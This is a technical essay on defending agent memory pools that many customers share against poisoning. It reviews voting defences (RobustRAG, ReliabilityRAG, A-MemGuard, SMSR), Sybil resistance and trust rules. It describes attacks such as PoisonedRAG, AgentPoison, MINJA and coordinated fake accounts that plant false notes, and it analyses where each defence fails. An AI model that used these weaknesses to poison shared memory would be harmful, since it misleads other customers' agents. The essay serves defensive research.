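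These attacks were fairly crude. The random numbers were much larger than honest updates, and Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully optimised attack could succeed with fewer fakes. They also configured each robust rule with the true number of fakes, as far as the rule allowed, but a real server would not know that number.

The median was still very useful once an identity check had kept the fakes out. When the largest real hospital reversed its own outcomes, the average score over three runs was 0.75 with plain averaging and 0.89 with the median. When the two largest did this, the scores were 0.41 and 0.89. Robust rules are meant for cases like these, where one or two hospitals out of ten are bad.

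### From numbers to sentences

Some parts of a pooled lesson are numbers, and a vendor can combine those by taking the median. Suppose six customers report how many seconds to wait after Stripe rejects a request for exceeding its rate limit, and their answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3,600. The median is 2, and it would still be 2 without the sixth customer's answer. But six sentences about whether a 200 response means success can't be ranked from low to high, so the vendor can't take their median or drop the highest and lowest.

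Krum seems easier to transfer because it needs only distances, which embeddings provide, but it could select a false note. It would choose the note most similar to the others, and embeddings reflect a note's subject rather than its truth, so true and false notes about Stripe's 200 responses are likely to be close together. Honest notes also vary in length, programming language and the product being sold, so a plainly worded false note can be closer to them than they are to one another, like the update with one altered parameter. Krum may also discard the only correct note about an obscure tax service because it looks like an outlier.

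FoolsGold's central assumption fails in a memory pool. If ten customers independently discover the same quirk in Stripe, their notes will look alike, and their agreement is good evidence that the quirk is real, but FoolsGold would treat it as a sign of fraud. An attacker with ten accounts could also have a language model word each note differently, which would serve the same purpose as the fake hospitals' noise. Differences in wording were enough to get PoisonedRAG's five texts past a duplicate filter.

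The idea behind FLTrust carries over better. A vendor can keep a small set of tasks with known answers, run an agent on them with and without a new lesson, and reject the lesson if the results get worse. SkillClaw's nightly test is similar, but it uses tasks from that day's customers, who may include the attacker. Like the server's data in FLTrust, the vendor's tasks would not cover every case. If none of them involves a refused Stripe payment, a lesson about refused payments does not change the results, whether it is true or false. The vendor then has to either admit lessons its tests do not cover or reject them all and lose the rare knowledge that makes pooling worthwhile.

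Tolerance limits also apply to each claim separately. A pool may have 10,000 contributors, but if only five have reported on a particular tax service, n is five for any claim about it. Even when a claim can be expressed as a number, tolerating one bad contributor requires at least three contributors in total for the median, five for Krum and seven for Bulyan. None of these rules can identify the honest contributor when there are only two and they disagree.

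## Voting across retrieved records

A vendor can count votes across retrieved notes, even though it can't take the median of six sentences about Stripe. Suppose the charity's agent retrieves ten notes and needs to know whether a 200 response means that a payment went through. Normally the model reads all ten notes together, and one persuasive note can decide the answer. The system could instead ask the same question ten times, show the model a different note each time, and take the most common answer. A false note then affects only one of the ten votes, however persuasive it is. Researchers call this approach isolate-then-aggregate.

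### RobustRAG: a guarantee for retrieved text

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system of this kind, RobustRAG. The system has a certificate, which is a proved limit on what an attacker can achieve under stated assumptions.

The certificate is simplest for questions with a fixed list of answers. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker can insert at most b of them. The inserted passages push out the b lowest-ranked honest ones, so k − b honest passages remain. The attacker cannot change the result if, among those honest passages,

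votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > b

If one of ten retrieved passages is poisoned, the other nine votes are unaffected. If they split 6 to 3, the attacker can only make it 6 to 4. If they split 5 to 4, the attacker can force a tie, and the majority answer is no longer guaranteed to win. These limits hold whatever the poisoned passage says, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

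Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. Another version chooses each next word by running the model on each passage separately and adding up the probabilities it assigns to each possible word. No probability can exceed 1, so a single bad passage can change the gap between two words' totals by at most 1.

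Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with the model Mistral 7B on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a benchmark about recent news, with ten Google results per question. On a multiple-choice version, the system answered 81% correctly without an attack, and 71% were certified against any single bad passage. With short free-text answers and RobustRAG's keyword version, the figures were 71% and 38%. Two known attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases without a defence, but in at most 15% with RobustRAG.

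The certified share falls to zero when half of the passages are bad, so a vote would not have stopped PoisonedRAG's main attack, which supplied nearly all the retrieved passages. Computing the certificate also requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so it measures a system's performance on a benchmark. A vendor cannot use it to check whether a particular answer to the charity is safe.

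### ReliabilityRAG: voting on which documents to read

Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the vote to choose which documents the model reads for its final answer. The model first answers the question from each document separately. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks contradictions. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers do not conflict, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and the main model reads that group together. If seven of the charity's notes lead to "no" and three to "yes", the main model reads only the seven.

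The next table shows results with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection. The biography task requires a long answer, which another model scored out of 100.

| Task and defence | No attack | Bad document ranked first | Bad document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, no defence (% correct) | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| News questions, RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
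| News questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, no defence (score) | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Shen and colleagues also prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the contradiction detector makes few enough errors, the chance that a bad document survives shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. They assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is doubtful when one attacker writes several notes. If the detector misses the contradiction in one note, it will probably miss it in similar ones.

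For larger sets of documents, the system draws small random samples, answers from each sample and votes over the samples. In the paper's worked example, bad documents have 10% of the total weight in the draw, so a sample of two is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. With 20 samples, the chance that more than half are contaminated is at most

exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.021

But Shen and colleagues' proof that the vote withstands contamination of nearly half the samples assumes a perfect contradiction detector. For an imperfect detector, their theorem allows contamination of only a fifth. The 0.5 in the formula then becomes 0.8, and the limit rises from 2.1% to 99.6%, which is no protection. The weakness is in the guarantee, since the system did much better than that in practice.

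ReliabilityRAG treats higher-ranked documents as more reliable, because two decades of work against manipulation have made it hard to reach the top of a web search. With Mistral 7B and 50 documents, the system selected a bad document for 61% of questions when that document ranked first and for under 1% when it ranked last. Ranking would be a weaker safeguard in a memory pool, where an attacker can take the top place with a well-matched note.

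The number of useful votes can also be much smaller than the number of documents. On average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer. The system removes a document if the model answers "I don't know" after reading it, so ten documents may supply only two or three informed votes.

Shen and colleagues also tested a false claim worded so that it would not contradict the correct answer. When placed first, it entered the selected group more often, for 72% of questions, but accuracy did not fall. The model usually gave the answer that the other documents supported.

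Both research teams had in mind collections such as the web, which users of the system do not write to as they work. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, is only partly right to argue that these guarantees therefore don't cover agent memory, where customers add records all the time. The proofs depend on how many bad records the system retrieves, not on when those records entered the store. But that number is hard to limit in a live pool, because an attacker can keep adding notes until they fill half of the results.

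### A-MemGuard: comparing how an agent would use each memory

An agent's memories are often records of past tasks, which do not answer a question directly. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts voting to such records. For each retrieved record, the model explains how it would use that record to handle the current request. The system reduces each explanation to a short chain of steps and removes records whose chains differ too much from the rest. If three records lead the agent to look up the patient named in the request and a fourth leads it to another patient, the system removes the fourth. The system also stores the rejected reasoning, and the agent revises any later plan that resembles it.

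Wei and colleagues attacked a medical-records agent with AgentPoison, which writes directly to memory. They tested two models, each with two search systems, DPR and REALM.

| Model and search system | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, A-MemGuard (%) | Accuracy without an attack, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 | 36.2 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPR | 100 | 36.2 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
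| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 | 12.8 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, REALM | 100 | 6.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 |

According to its abstract, *A-MemGuard* reduces attack success by over 95% with minimal loss of the agent's usefulness. That figure fits the retrieval stage of these tests, where the share of successful attacks fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but it overstates the effect on the finished task. The loss of usefulness was also far from minimal in two of the four rows. Against MINJA, which poisons memory through ordinary queries, attack success fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and 23% with Llama.

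The check worked better when the agent retrieved more records. In one of the medical set-ups, retrieving eight instead of two cut AgentPoison's success rate from 42.1% to 4.3%. The improvement depends on most of the extra records being benign, and Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious.

Later tests were less favourable, mainly because the check also rejected many harmless records. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that the official code flagged 72–81% of malicious records and 41–48% of harmless ones. In a smaller test, Ahad and colleagues found that the check caught 7 of 14 malicious entries and blocked 8 of 10 harmless ones.

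According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the check works against a few bad records but fails once an attacker has added enough consistent ones to form the consensus. The check also needs more than one record to compare, so the version in *MemForm* (2026) doesn't run when an agent retrieves only one. This is likely to happen when a customer asks an unusual question.

### SMSR: signatures and random subsets

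Sharma's SMSR was designed for memory that many users write to, and it has two parts. The first part signs each record. When the agent saves a record, the vendor's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record's content, session and time. At retrieval, the system discards any record without a valid signature. This stops an intruder who gets into the database but does not have the key. In Sharma's tests, it cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

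The signature does not prevent attacks by a genuine customer. If the web shop misleads its own agent, the agent saves the false note through the normal process, and the server signs it. With signatures alone, such attacks still succeeded 93–100% of the time.

The second part is a vote. The system fetches the 20 signed records that best match the query. The agent then answers the query five times, each time using five records drawn at random from those 20. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins.

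If m is the number of candidates, t the number of bad ones among them and k the number drawn, the chance that a run contains no bad record is

P(clean) = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one bad record among 20, a draw of five includes it a quarter of the time, so P(clean) is 0.75. Ranking first gives the bad record no advantage, because every candidate has the same chance of being drawn.

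Now assume that every run containing a bad record gives the attacker's answer and that no other run does. If q = 1 − P(clean), the chance that the attacker wins at least three of the five runs is

P(at least 3 of 5) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 0.25, the three terms are 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to about 10.4%. The limit rises quickly with more bad records.

| Bad records among 20 candidates | Chance that a run includes at least one (%) | Limit on attack success with five runs (%) |
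|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 60.1 | 68.4 |

Voting helps only while fewer than half of the runs are likely to be contaminated. With three bad records, a single run would be safer than a vote among five, and a vote among seven would raise the limit to 71%. Keeping the limit near 10% requires about 19 candidates for each bad record, or 57 for three.

Sharma tested the system on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, with 30 trials each. With one bad record and 20 honest ones in the store, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of trials (95% confidence interval 5.8–10.9%), below the limit of 10.4%. The success rate was also 8.0% with a second model. With ten honest records, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials, below the limit of 41.5%. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which saved the false claim on its own. The attack succeeded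 65.3% of the time without the defence and 5.3% with it.

The system treats a rare correct note the same way as a rare planted false one. Suppose only one customer has noticed that Stripe returns 200 for refused requests, and the other 19 candidates are about something else. Each run draws the correct note a quarter of the time, so that note wins a majority only about 10% of the time. Fetching more candidates makes this worse unless the additional notes address the same question. If the pool has only five notes about an obscure tax service, a set of 57 candidates would mostly be about other subjects.

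A simpler method did better in Sharma's comparison. It answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. Sharma calls this an A-MemGuard-style baseline, although A-MemGuard compares memories with one another. The attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials against the simpler method, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. Sharma describes these rates as comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but if the trials were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The simpler method has no certificate, though, and it ignores memory whenever memory contradicts the answer the model would give without it, even if the memory is a correct note about a recent change to Stripe.

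### What counts as the same answer

The way a system counts votes can change which answer wins. Suppose two of five runs include a false record and both answer "The limit is $50,000." The three clean runs fail to find the limit, and each says so in different words. If the system counts exact wording, the false answer wins because it has two votes and each of the others has one. If the system groups answers by meaning, the false answer loses three to two. Exact matching helps attackers because a specific false claim tends to produce the same sentence every time.

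In a test on 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time with exact matching and 13.3% of the time when a judge labelled the same answers. The 13.3% was partly luck, since the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time in the larger test with ten honest records.

SMSR also counts answers by meaning, so if "malicious" is the most common label, the system returns an answer that its own judge labelled malicious. If the judge could reliably recognise malicious answers, the system could discard them and would not need a vote. In the experiment, each question came with a known correct answer and a known false one. A judge in a live product would have neither, and no model can determine from general knowledge whether an unfamiliar company's spending limit is $5,000 or $50,000. Two judge models agreed on 97.6% of 84 answers, but this does not show that either could judge without being given the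 answer.

A safer design would group answers by meaning without deciding which group is malicious, much as ReliabilityRAG does with contradictions. It could require three matching answers out of five and otherwise return no answer. This would also close a gap in Sharma's proof, which assumes that an attacker needs at least three contaminated runs to win. With three labels, five runs can produce two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither, and the attacker might win that tie with two contaminated runs. If every such tie went to the attacker, the limit for one bad record would be 36.7% instead of 10.4%.

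### Can a filter that reads only content be certified?

Sharma also presents a theorem that no fixed filter can guarantee protection if it judges records only by their content. Sharma argues that an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant text that contains a false claim and scores above the filter's threshold. Sharma concludes that a secure system must log each record's provenance, meaning where it came from, when it saves the record.

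The theorem is too broad as stated. A filter that rejects every record lets no attack through, so the theorem needs the condition that the filter admits useful honest records. The proof also covers only filters that compare a score with a threshold, and not other kinds, such as a filter that checks a claim about Stripe against Stripe's documentation.

The assumption about fluent text is also stronger than necessary. It requires that, for any query and any similarity threshold, some natural-sounding text matches the query that closely. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so they cannot come arbitrarily close to every possible vector. But an attacker only has to match the query about as well as honest notes do, and PoisonedRAG showed that this is easy. In Sharma's test, fluent false policies got past a filter for keywords, unusual text and off-topic content in all 15 scenarios.

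A better argument for the same conclusion is that identical text can be true or false, and can come from an honest customer or an attacker. The sentence "Stripe now returns 429 when it refuses a request" might be true this year and false next year, and either person could write it word for word. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish these cases. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly argues that a model's summary of malicious text is a genuine summary, and that nothing in its content separates it from a harmless one.

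Provenance alone doesn't show which customer's record to trust either, because both customers have valid signatures. It can let the vendor limit how many candidates come from one account, and SMSR's guarantee depends on such a limit. An attacker with several accounts could still exceed it.

A filter without a guarantee can also help. In *HEAMS* (2026), a language model screened records before they were saved and again after they were retrieved. The share of 360 attacks that influenced the agent's answer fell from 60.00% to 11.39%. An attacker who studied the filter might do better, which is the risk that a certificate is meant to rule out.

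### What voting costs and where it works

All four voting systems make the model do more work for each question. The accuracy figures below are for questions with no attack and come from different tests, so only the changes in accuracy are comparable.

| System | Work for each question | Accuracy, no defence → defence |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG (keywords, Mistral 7B) | One short answer per passage, then a final answer | News 69% → 71%; biographies 78.4 → 64.8 |
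| ReliabilityRAG (GPT-4o-mini) | One answer per document, a comparison of every pair, then a final answer | News 77% → 76%; biographies 81.0 → 80.1 |
| A-MemGuard (medical agent) | One explanation per record, a comparison, then a check against past errors | Between −11.7 and +1.3 points |
| SMSR (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Five answers and five judgements | 90% → 85% |

Delay can grow more slowly than the number of calls. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, since each call reads only one passage. SMSR makes ten calls instead of one, but Sharma estimates that running them in parallel would only double the waiting time. SMSR's loss of accuracy is uncertain because it was measured in 80 trials across four configurations. If each configuration had 20 trials, a single question would change its accuracy by five percentage points.

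Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, consider existing defences expensive and instead propose a filter that checks the records' metadata for signs of coordination. Its guarantee is also different. It limits how often the filter wrongly rejects honest records, but not the attacker's success.

Voting suits questions with short answers that a system can compare, such as whether a 200 response means success, which patient the user meant or how long to wait before retrying. It can also support a longer answer if the vote only selects the source documents, as ReliabilityRAG's biography scores show. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both assume that one document can answer the question alone. Xiang and colleagues did not resolve how to handle questions that require combining facts from several passages, where each passage alone might lead only to "I don't know".

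Plans and code are harder to vote on. Five correct Stripe integrations could differ in almost every line, and taking the most common version of each line could produce a program that does not run. An agent can't send a payment five times and keep the most common result, so it has to vote on the proposed action before carrying it out. A distilled skill is a single text, so the vendor has to hold any vote before distillation, while there are still separate records to compare.

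Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each. The charity's agent could use such a vote to settle whether a 200 response means success before it writes the checkout code. But it would first have to identify this as a question to vote on, and a poisoned skill that leaves out the check on Stripe's reply gives it no reason to do so.

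## Checking that confirmations come from independent customers

A vendor might admit a lesson to the pool only after three customers have confirmed it. Voting across retrieved notes and looking for recurring patterns also rely on agreement as evidence. But three matching records are strong evidence only if three customers learned the same thing independently, and a count of records doesn't show whether they did.

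Suppose the pool holds three records that make the same claim about how Stripe reports declined payments. The records could have entered the pool in several ways.

| How the records arose | Records | Accounts | Owners | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer saved the claim three times | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An attacker invented the claim and saved it from three accounts | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
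| Three honest customers repeated the same earlier lesson | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three honest customers each tested Stripe themselves | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rule that counts records accepts the claim in every row. A rule that counts accounts rejects the single customer's claim, and one that counts owners also rejects the attacker's, but both still accept the claim from the three customers who repeated an earlier lesson. If a customer's own observation is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, three separate observations put the odds in favour of the claim at 4³, or 64 to 1, while one observation that three customers repeat leaves them at 4 to 1.

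A customer who follows a lesson and has no trouble adds some evidence, but often very little. In the earlier illustration, nine out of ten sessions that relied on the false Stripe note went well. If a true note never causes trouble, each trouble-free session multiplies the odds that the note is true by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. About 40 such sessions would provide as much evidence as three separate tests.

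### Douceur's result on fake identities

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), explained why a system struggles to tell three participants from one participant with three identities. The paper considers a network of computers that know one another only through messages, with no central authority to vouch for anyone. A computer in this network can check that two others are distinct only by setting a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. Douceur proved four limits on such checks:

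- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants.
- Unless every identity takes the test at the same time, one attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same machine.
- If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, q attackers can vouch for any number of fakes.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can create one identity for every q honest members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that makes 100 identities.

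An agent vendor can act as the central authority because it opens the accounts, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out protecting a vendor's pool. But it means that customers vouching for one another cannot replace identity checks by the vendor. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity, and in practice this takes a manual or in-person check.

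Douceur also warned about systems that rely on someone else's identity checks. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocated. Proposed privacy features for a newer version of the internet protocol would have removed much of the network's protection against fake identities, without any change to the network itself. Similarly, Mozilla.ai's cq exchange accepts GitHub and Google logins, so the number of identities one person can have there depends on how easily those two companies hand out accounts.

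### The gate in the PoisonedEvolution study

Chen and colleagues piloted a check of this kind against their own attack on shared skills. Their gate lets a behaviour into a skill only if records from at least three users and three clusters support it, where a cluster is a group that appears to share an origin. It also rejects a candidate if one source supplies most of the support, and it penalises records whose text overlaps heavily. In the setting where three planted records in 30 had always succeeded, the gate blocked all 25 attempts. It accepted the one honest control, a lesson based on five varied sessions.

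The 25 blocked attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the planted records in each trial came from one cluster and a rule that requires three clusters had to reject them. An attacker could spread the same three records over three accounts, which would meet the required number of users without any extra records and leave each account with only a third of the support. PoisonedEvolution already varies the task and wording between records, which keeps the overlap down. The attacker would still have to make the accounts look like separate clusters, and the difficulty of that depends on what the vendor can see, such as payment details. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated accounts may imitate diversity.

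They also assumed that the system already knew which records supported which candidate. In a working pool, a model would have to determine this, and it might fail to match two differently worded records that recommend the same thing.

The single control, an honest lesson that the gate accepted, provides almost no evidence about how many useful lessons the gate would reject. A gate that rejected 90% of honest lessons would still have a one-in-ten chance of accepting this one.

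### MemShield: signs of coordination

A vendor can also look for signs that several accounts are working together. MemShield, by Deshmukh and Das, examines together the records that an agent retrieves from memory. It checks whether the same writers keep appearing, whether the records arrived in a burst, and whether they come from overlapping contexts. It flags clearly suspicious groups without a language model, has a model judge borderline ones, and lets the rest through.

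Deshmukh and Das tested 12 attacks on 48 combinations of language model, search system and dataset. MemShield raised the median share of poisoning caught from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. Judging each entry separately caught none of the poisoning with Mistral 7B and 31% of it with Llama 3.1 70B. The metadata check caught at least 93% with both models.

MemShield's guarantee limits false alarms to about 8.2% of clean groups on average. Guarantees of this type assume that future honest records resemble the honest records used to set the threshold. That assumption would fail if Stripe changed its interface and dozens of honest customers saved similar notes within an hour. MemShield, like FoolsGold, could then flag honest agreement as fraud. A patient attacker might also evade detection by writing from unconnected accounts several weeks apart.

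### cq's trust rules

Wilson's design for cq combines reputation, confirmation from varied sources, anomaly detection and human review. A contributor gains reputation when other agents independently confirm that a note solved their problem. According to *Architecture*, the project's technical description, confirmation by three agents from three organisations carries more weight than by 800 agents from two. The system flags any contributor who supplies a disproportionate share of the notes. Contributors with good reputations do not get a lighter human review.

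Preferring confirmations from three organisations over confirmations from 800 agents stops one company from confirming its own note hundreds of times. But an attacker could register three organisations, so the rule is only as strong as the check on what counts as an organisation. Wilson leaves open how to do that check, with options ranging from ordinary logins to decentralised identity systems. Wilson also suggests making new claims hard to submit and confirmations easy. That would discourage a flood of false notes, but an attacker who got one note in could easily support it with fake confirmations.

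A system could also charge contributors a deposit, which they lose if a note turns out to be bad, but a rich company could accept losing its deposits to fill the commons with advice to use its own product. Wilson calls this "pay to pollute" and would give deposits less weight than confirmation by others and human review.

Human review has limits too. Wilson acknowledges that reviewers judge whether a note looks correct, general and safe, but cannot reproduce the conditions in which an agent made the observation. A false note about an undocumented quirk can therefore look as plausible to them as a true one.

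Much of this design was still a plan when cq exchange launched.

| Part of the design | Status at the launch of cq exchange |
|---|---|
| Login through GitHub or Google | Working |
| Agents confirm or flag notes, and confirmation raises a note's confidence from its starting value of 0.5 | Working |
| A person accepts or rejects a note before agents can retrieve it from a remote store | Working |
| Outsiders nominate notes for the public commons | In development |
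| Reputation, extra weight for varied confirmation, anomaly detection | Planned for the third of four phases |

The parts that already work do little to establish that confirmations are independent. In a private store on *cq exchange*, the owner of the agent that proposed a note also reviews it, and any confirmations come from that owner's other agents. This is harmless while nobody else reads the store, but it would matter if those confirmations counted towards admitting the note to the commons.

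### Deliberative Curation: reputation and hidden votes

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out rules for a knowledge base that AI agents review themselves. A proposed entry goes live if no established agent objects within a few hours. An objection leads to a discussion and a vote, in which agents with better records have more weight. An arbiter settles unclear results.

New accounts get a fixed minimum weight, so m fake accounts add at most about m times that minimum to a vote. To use invented numbers, if a new account has a weight of 0.01 and a trusted reviewer has a weight of 1, fifty fakes count for half a reviewer and 2,000 count for twenty. Johnson admits that an attacker can create agent accounts for almost nothing and could outvote trusted reviewers with enough of them. The paper recommends limiting account creation and imposing registration costs on the companies that run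 the agents. This bound on fake votes also applies only while the accounts are new. An attacker could raise each account's weight by doing honest work for a while, although the effort grows with the number of accounts.

Entries usually enter this knowledge base without confirmation, because they are accepted if nobody objects. A false note about an obscure tax service could easily go unchallenged for a few hours if few agents know the service. Johnson would examine newcomers' entries more closely, but the paper's simulation leaves out acceptance by default and puts every entry to a vote.

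The simulation had 100 agents with programmed behaviour and no language models. Five agents reviewed each entry. Some agents were honest, some were malicious, some approved everything, some malfunctioned and some copied the voter with the best reputation. The table shows the percentage of accepted entries that met the quality standard.

| Rule | 40% honest, 10% malicious | 25% honest, 20% malicious |
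|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9 | 43.0 |
| Simple majority | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| Johnson's protocol | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Johnson's protocol with votes visible | 74.4 | 72.1 |

Weighting votes by reputation added 3.2 points in the first setting and 6.9 in the second, and hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more. The size of the effect depends on Johnson's choice to make a tenth of the agents copycats. Still, a vendor could easily apply the idea by not showing an agent how many others have confirmed a lesson until it has reported its own result.

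The simulation had a fixed population, so it does not test an attacker who opens many accounts. Johnson also lists problems that the rules do not solve, including reviewers that share a model and its blind spots, malicious text aimed at the reviewers, and topics with few participants. Community Notes, where users of X rate corrections to posts, provides a little evidence on the last problem. Johnson replayed 1,670 notes, and on the 198 with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the official outcome 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. The difference is about three notes, and the raters were people rather than AI agents.

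### Honest customers who share a source

After verifying every owner, a vendor would still have to deal with honest customers who repeat the same earlier lesson. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to the reports already collected, whoever sends it.

Bara proves that no rule can reliably identify such reports from their content alone. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each customer is right 70% of the time. Two customers report that it is true. If the second copied the first, the probability that the claim is true is 0.7. If they observed it separately, the probability is

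0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845

The vendor receives the same two reports in both cases, so any probability it assigns will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them, which is half the gap between the two correct probabilities. The theorem rules out only a method that is right in every case without knowing where the reports came from, so similar wording can still be a useful hint that one customer copied another.

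Bara also measured what happens when a system ignores shared sources. A small language model estimated the revenue of invented companies from memos, and a simple method combined the estimates as if each were separate evidence. The method produced ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. They contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, they contained it 92.7% of the time.

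Rereading a memo helped little because the model tended to repeat its own mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two reports, then m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

separate ones. Bara's estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81, so the 32 reports were worth about 1.2. Customers whose agents run on the same model may repeat one another's mistakes in a similar way. That is a good reason for cq's plan to show which families of models have confirmed a note.

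In another experiment, Bara tried to count sources by grouping reports with similar wording. Four reports on a company came from either one memo or four, and a program gave their explanations either similar or different vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary shifted the estimated number of sources by 1.4, while changing the real number from one to four shifted it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bara designed the wording to mislead, so the experiment shows that this method can fail badly but not how often it would. The penalty for overlapping text in Chen and colleagues' gate carries the same risk. It could count against three honest customers whose agents describe a Stripe error in the same standard terms, while an attacker who rewords each record avoids it.

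A vendor can log which lessons each agent retrieved, which is information that the rule in Bara's theorem lacks. If an agent had already read the Stripe lesson, the vendor can count its confirmation as use of the lesson rather than a new discovery. Chen and colleagues suggest a related test, in which the vendor runs tasks without the candidate skill to see whether the same behaviour still appears. This would help break the feedback loop in which agents' use of a lesson counts as evidence for it.

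The vendor's logs don't cover what customers learn elsewhere. Three customers might have read the same mistaken blog post. An attacker could also put a false claim on a web page that many customers' agents read. Three genuine customers would then record the claim, and the attacker wouldn't need an account. Bara points out that provenance records cannot rule out a common source that nobody recorded, and that participants may lie about their sources to appear independent.

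### Do paying customers solve the identity problem?

Fake customers are harder to create when a vendor sells to businesses than on an open network, because each new account costs money and leaves a payment trail. Suppose the cheapest plan costs $50 a month and the vendor counts confirmations only from customers who have paid for three months. Three accounts would then cost an attacker $450. That price would deter a prankster, but probably not a criminal who expects to divert payments or a company that wants agents to recommend its product.

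Douceur's first limit also applies to money, since an attacker with 100 times the smallest customer's budget can afford 100 accounts. Three confirmations cost $450 whether the lesson will reach 100 customers or 100,000, so a larger pool is a better target.

The vendor can make it harder to fake independent customers by checking company registrations and by counting all accounts with the same payer as one customer. Counting by payer also stops a company with 500 users from confirming its own habits. It would not catch a consultancy that sets up agents for twenty clients and makes the same mistake in all of them.

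Free trials undo the advantage if the vendor counts confirmations from trial accounts. The vendor can fairly easily prevent this by ignoring those confirmations while still letting trial users read shared lessons. Stolen accounts are harder to handle because they belong to real companies with real payment histories and would pass every identity check. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if the authority finds and revokes lost or stolen identities. The vendor has little reason to investigate a stolen account if the attacker uses it for only a few plausible tasks.

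### What happens to rare but correct lessons

Any rule that requires several customers to agree will exclude some lessons that only one customer has learned. Suppose 20 customers use an obscure tax service, and each has a 5% chance of discovering and recording a particular quirk within a year. The chance that at least three do so is 7.5%, compared with 99.8% if 200 customers use the service. A threshold of three therefore excludes most of what customers learn about rarely used services, though it keeps almost all the useful lessons about popular ones. Yet newcomers to a rarely used service are the kind of users who gained most from pooling in the ShareMem experiments.

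Waiting for confirmation has another drawback. While the vendor withholds the first customer's note, other customers can provide independent evidence of the quirk, but only by running into the problem that the pool was supposed to help them avoid. If the vendor shares the note early, it spares them the trouble but gives up most of the independent evidence.

Reputation systems can penalise rare knowledge as well. In Johnson's protocol, a reviewer loses reputation by voting against the final decision, so the only agent that knows about the quirk can lose influence by voting correctly. Johnson partly offsets this with a bonus for agents whose disputes get a bad entry removed, but only agents that already have a high reputation may file disputes.

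The vendor could accept a single confirmation for services with few users. This would recover the missing lessons but make those services the easiest to attack, and they have the fewest customers who could spot a false note. It would be better for the vendor to test the claim itself where possible. A single request that triggers the tax service's quirk is stronger evidence than any number of copied confirmations. The vendor would need an account with the service and a safe way to run the test, and would have to repeat the test when the service changed.

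## Separating customers, limiting authority and removing bad entries

Some false lessons will get into a pool despite identity checks and confirmation rules. The vendor can still limit which customers' agents read these lessons and what those agents may do as a result, and can remove the lessons once somebody notices them.

### Keeping customers' memories apart

A vendor can keep the memories of its customers (often called tenants) apart in several ways. It can give each customer a separate store, so that a search of one customer's memory cannot return another's notes. It can keep all the notes in one database, tag each with its customer, and have the server filter every search by that tag. It can also restrict each agent's credentials so that the database refuses requests for another customer's notes, even if an attacker tricks the agent into making them. The server should take the customer's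 identity from the login, not from the agent.

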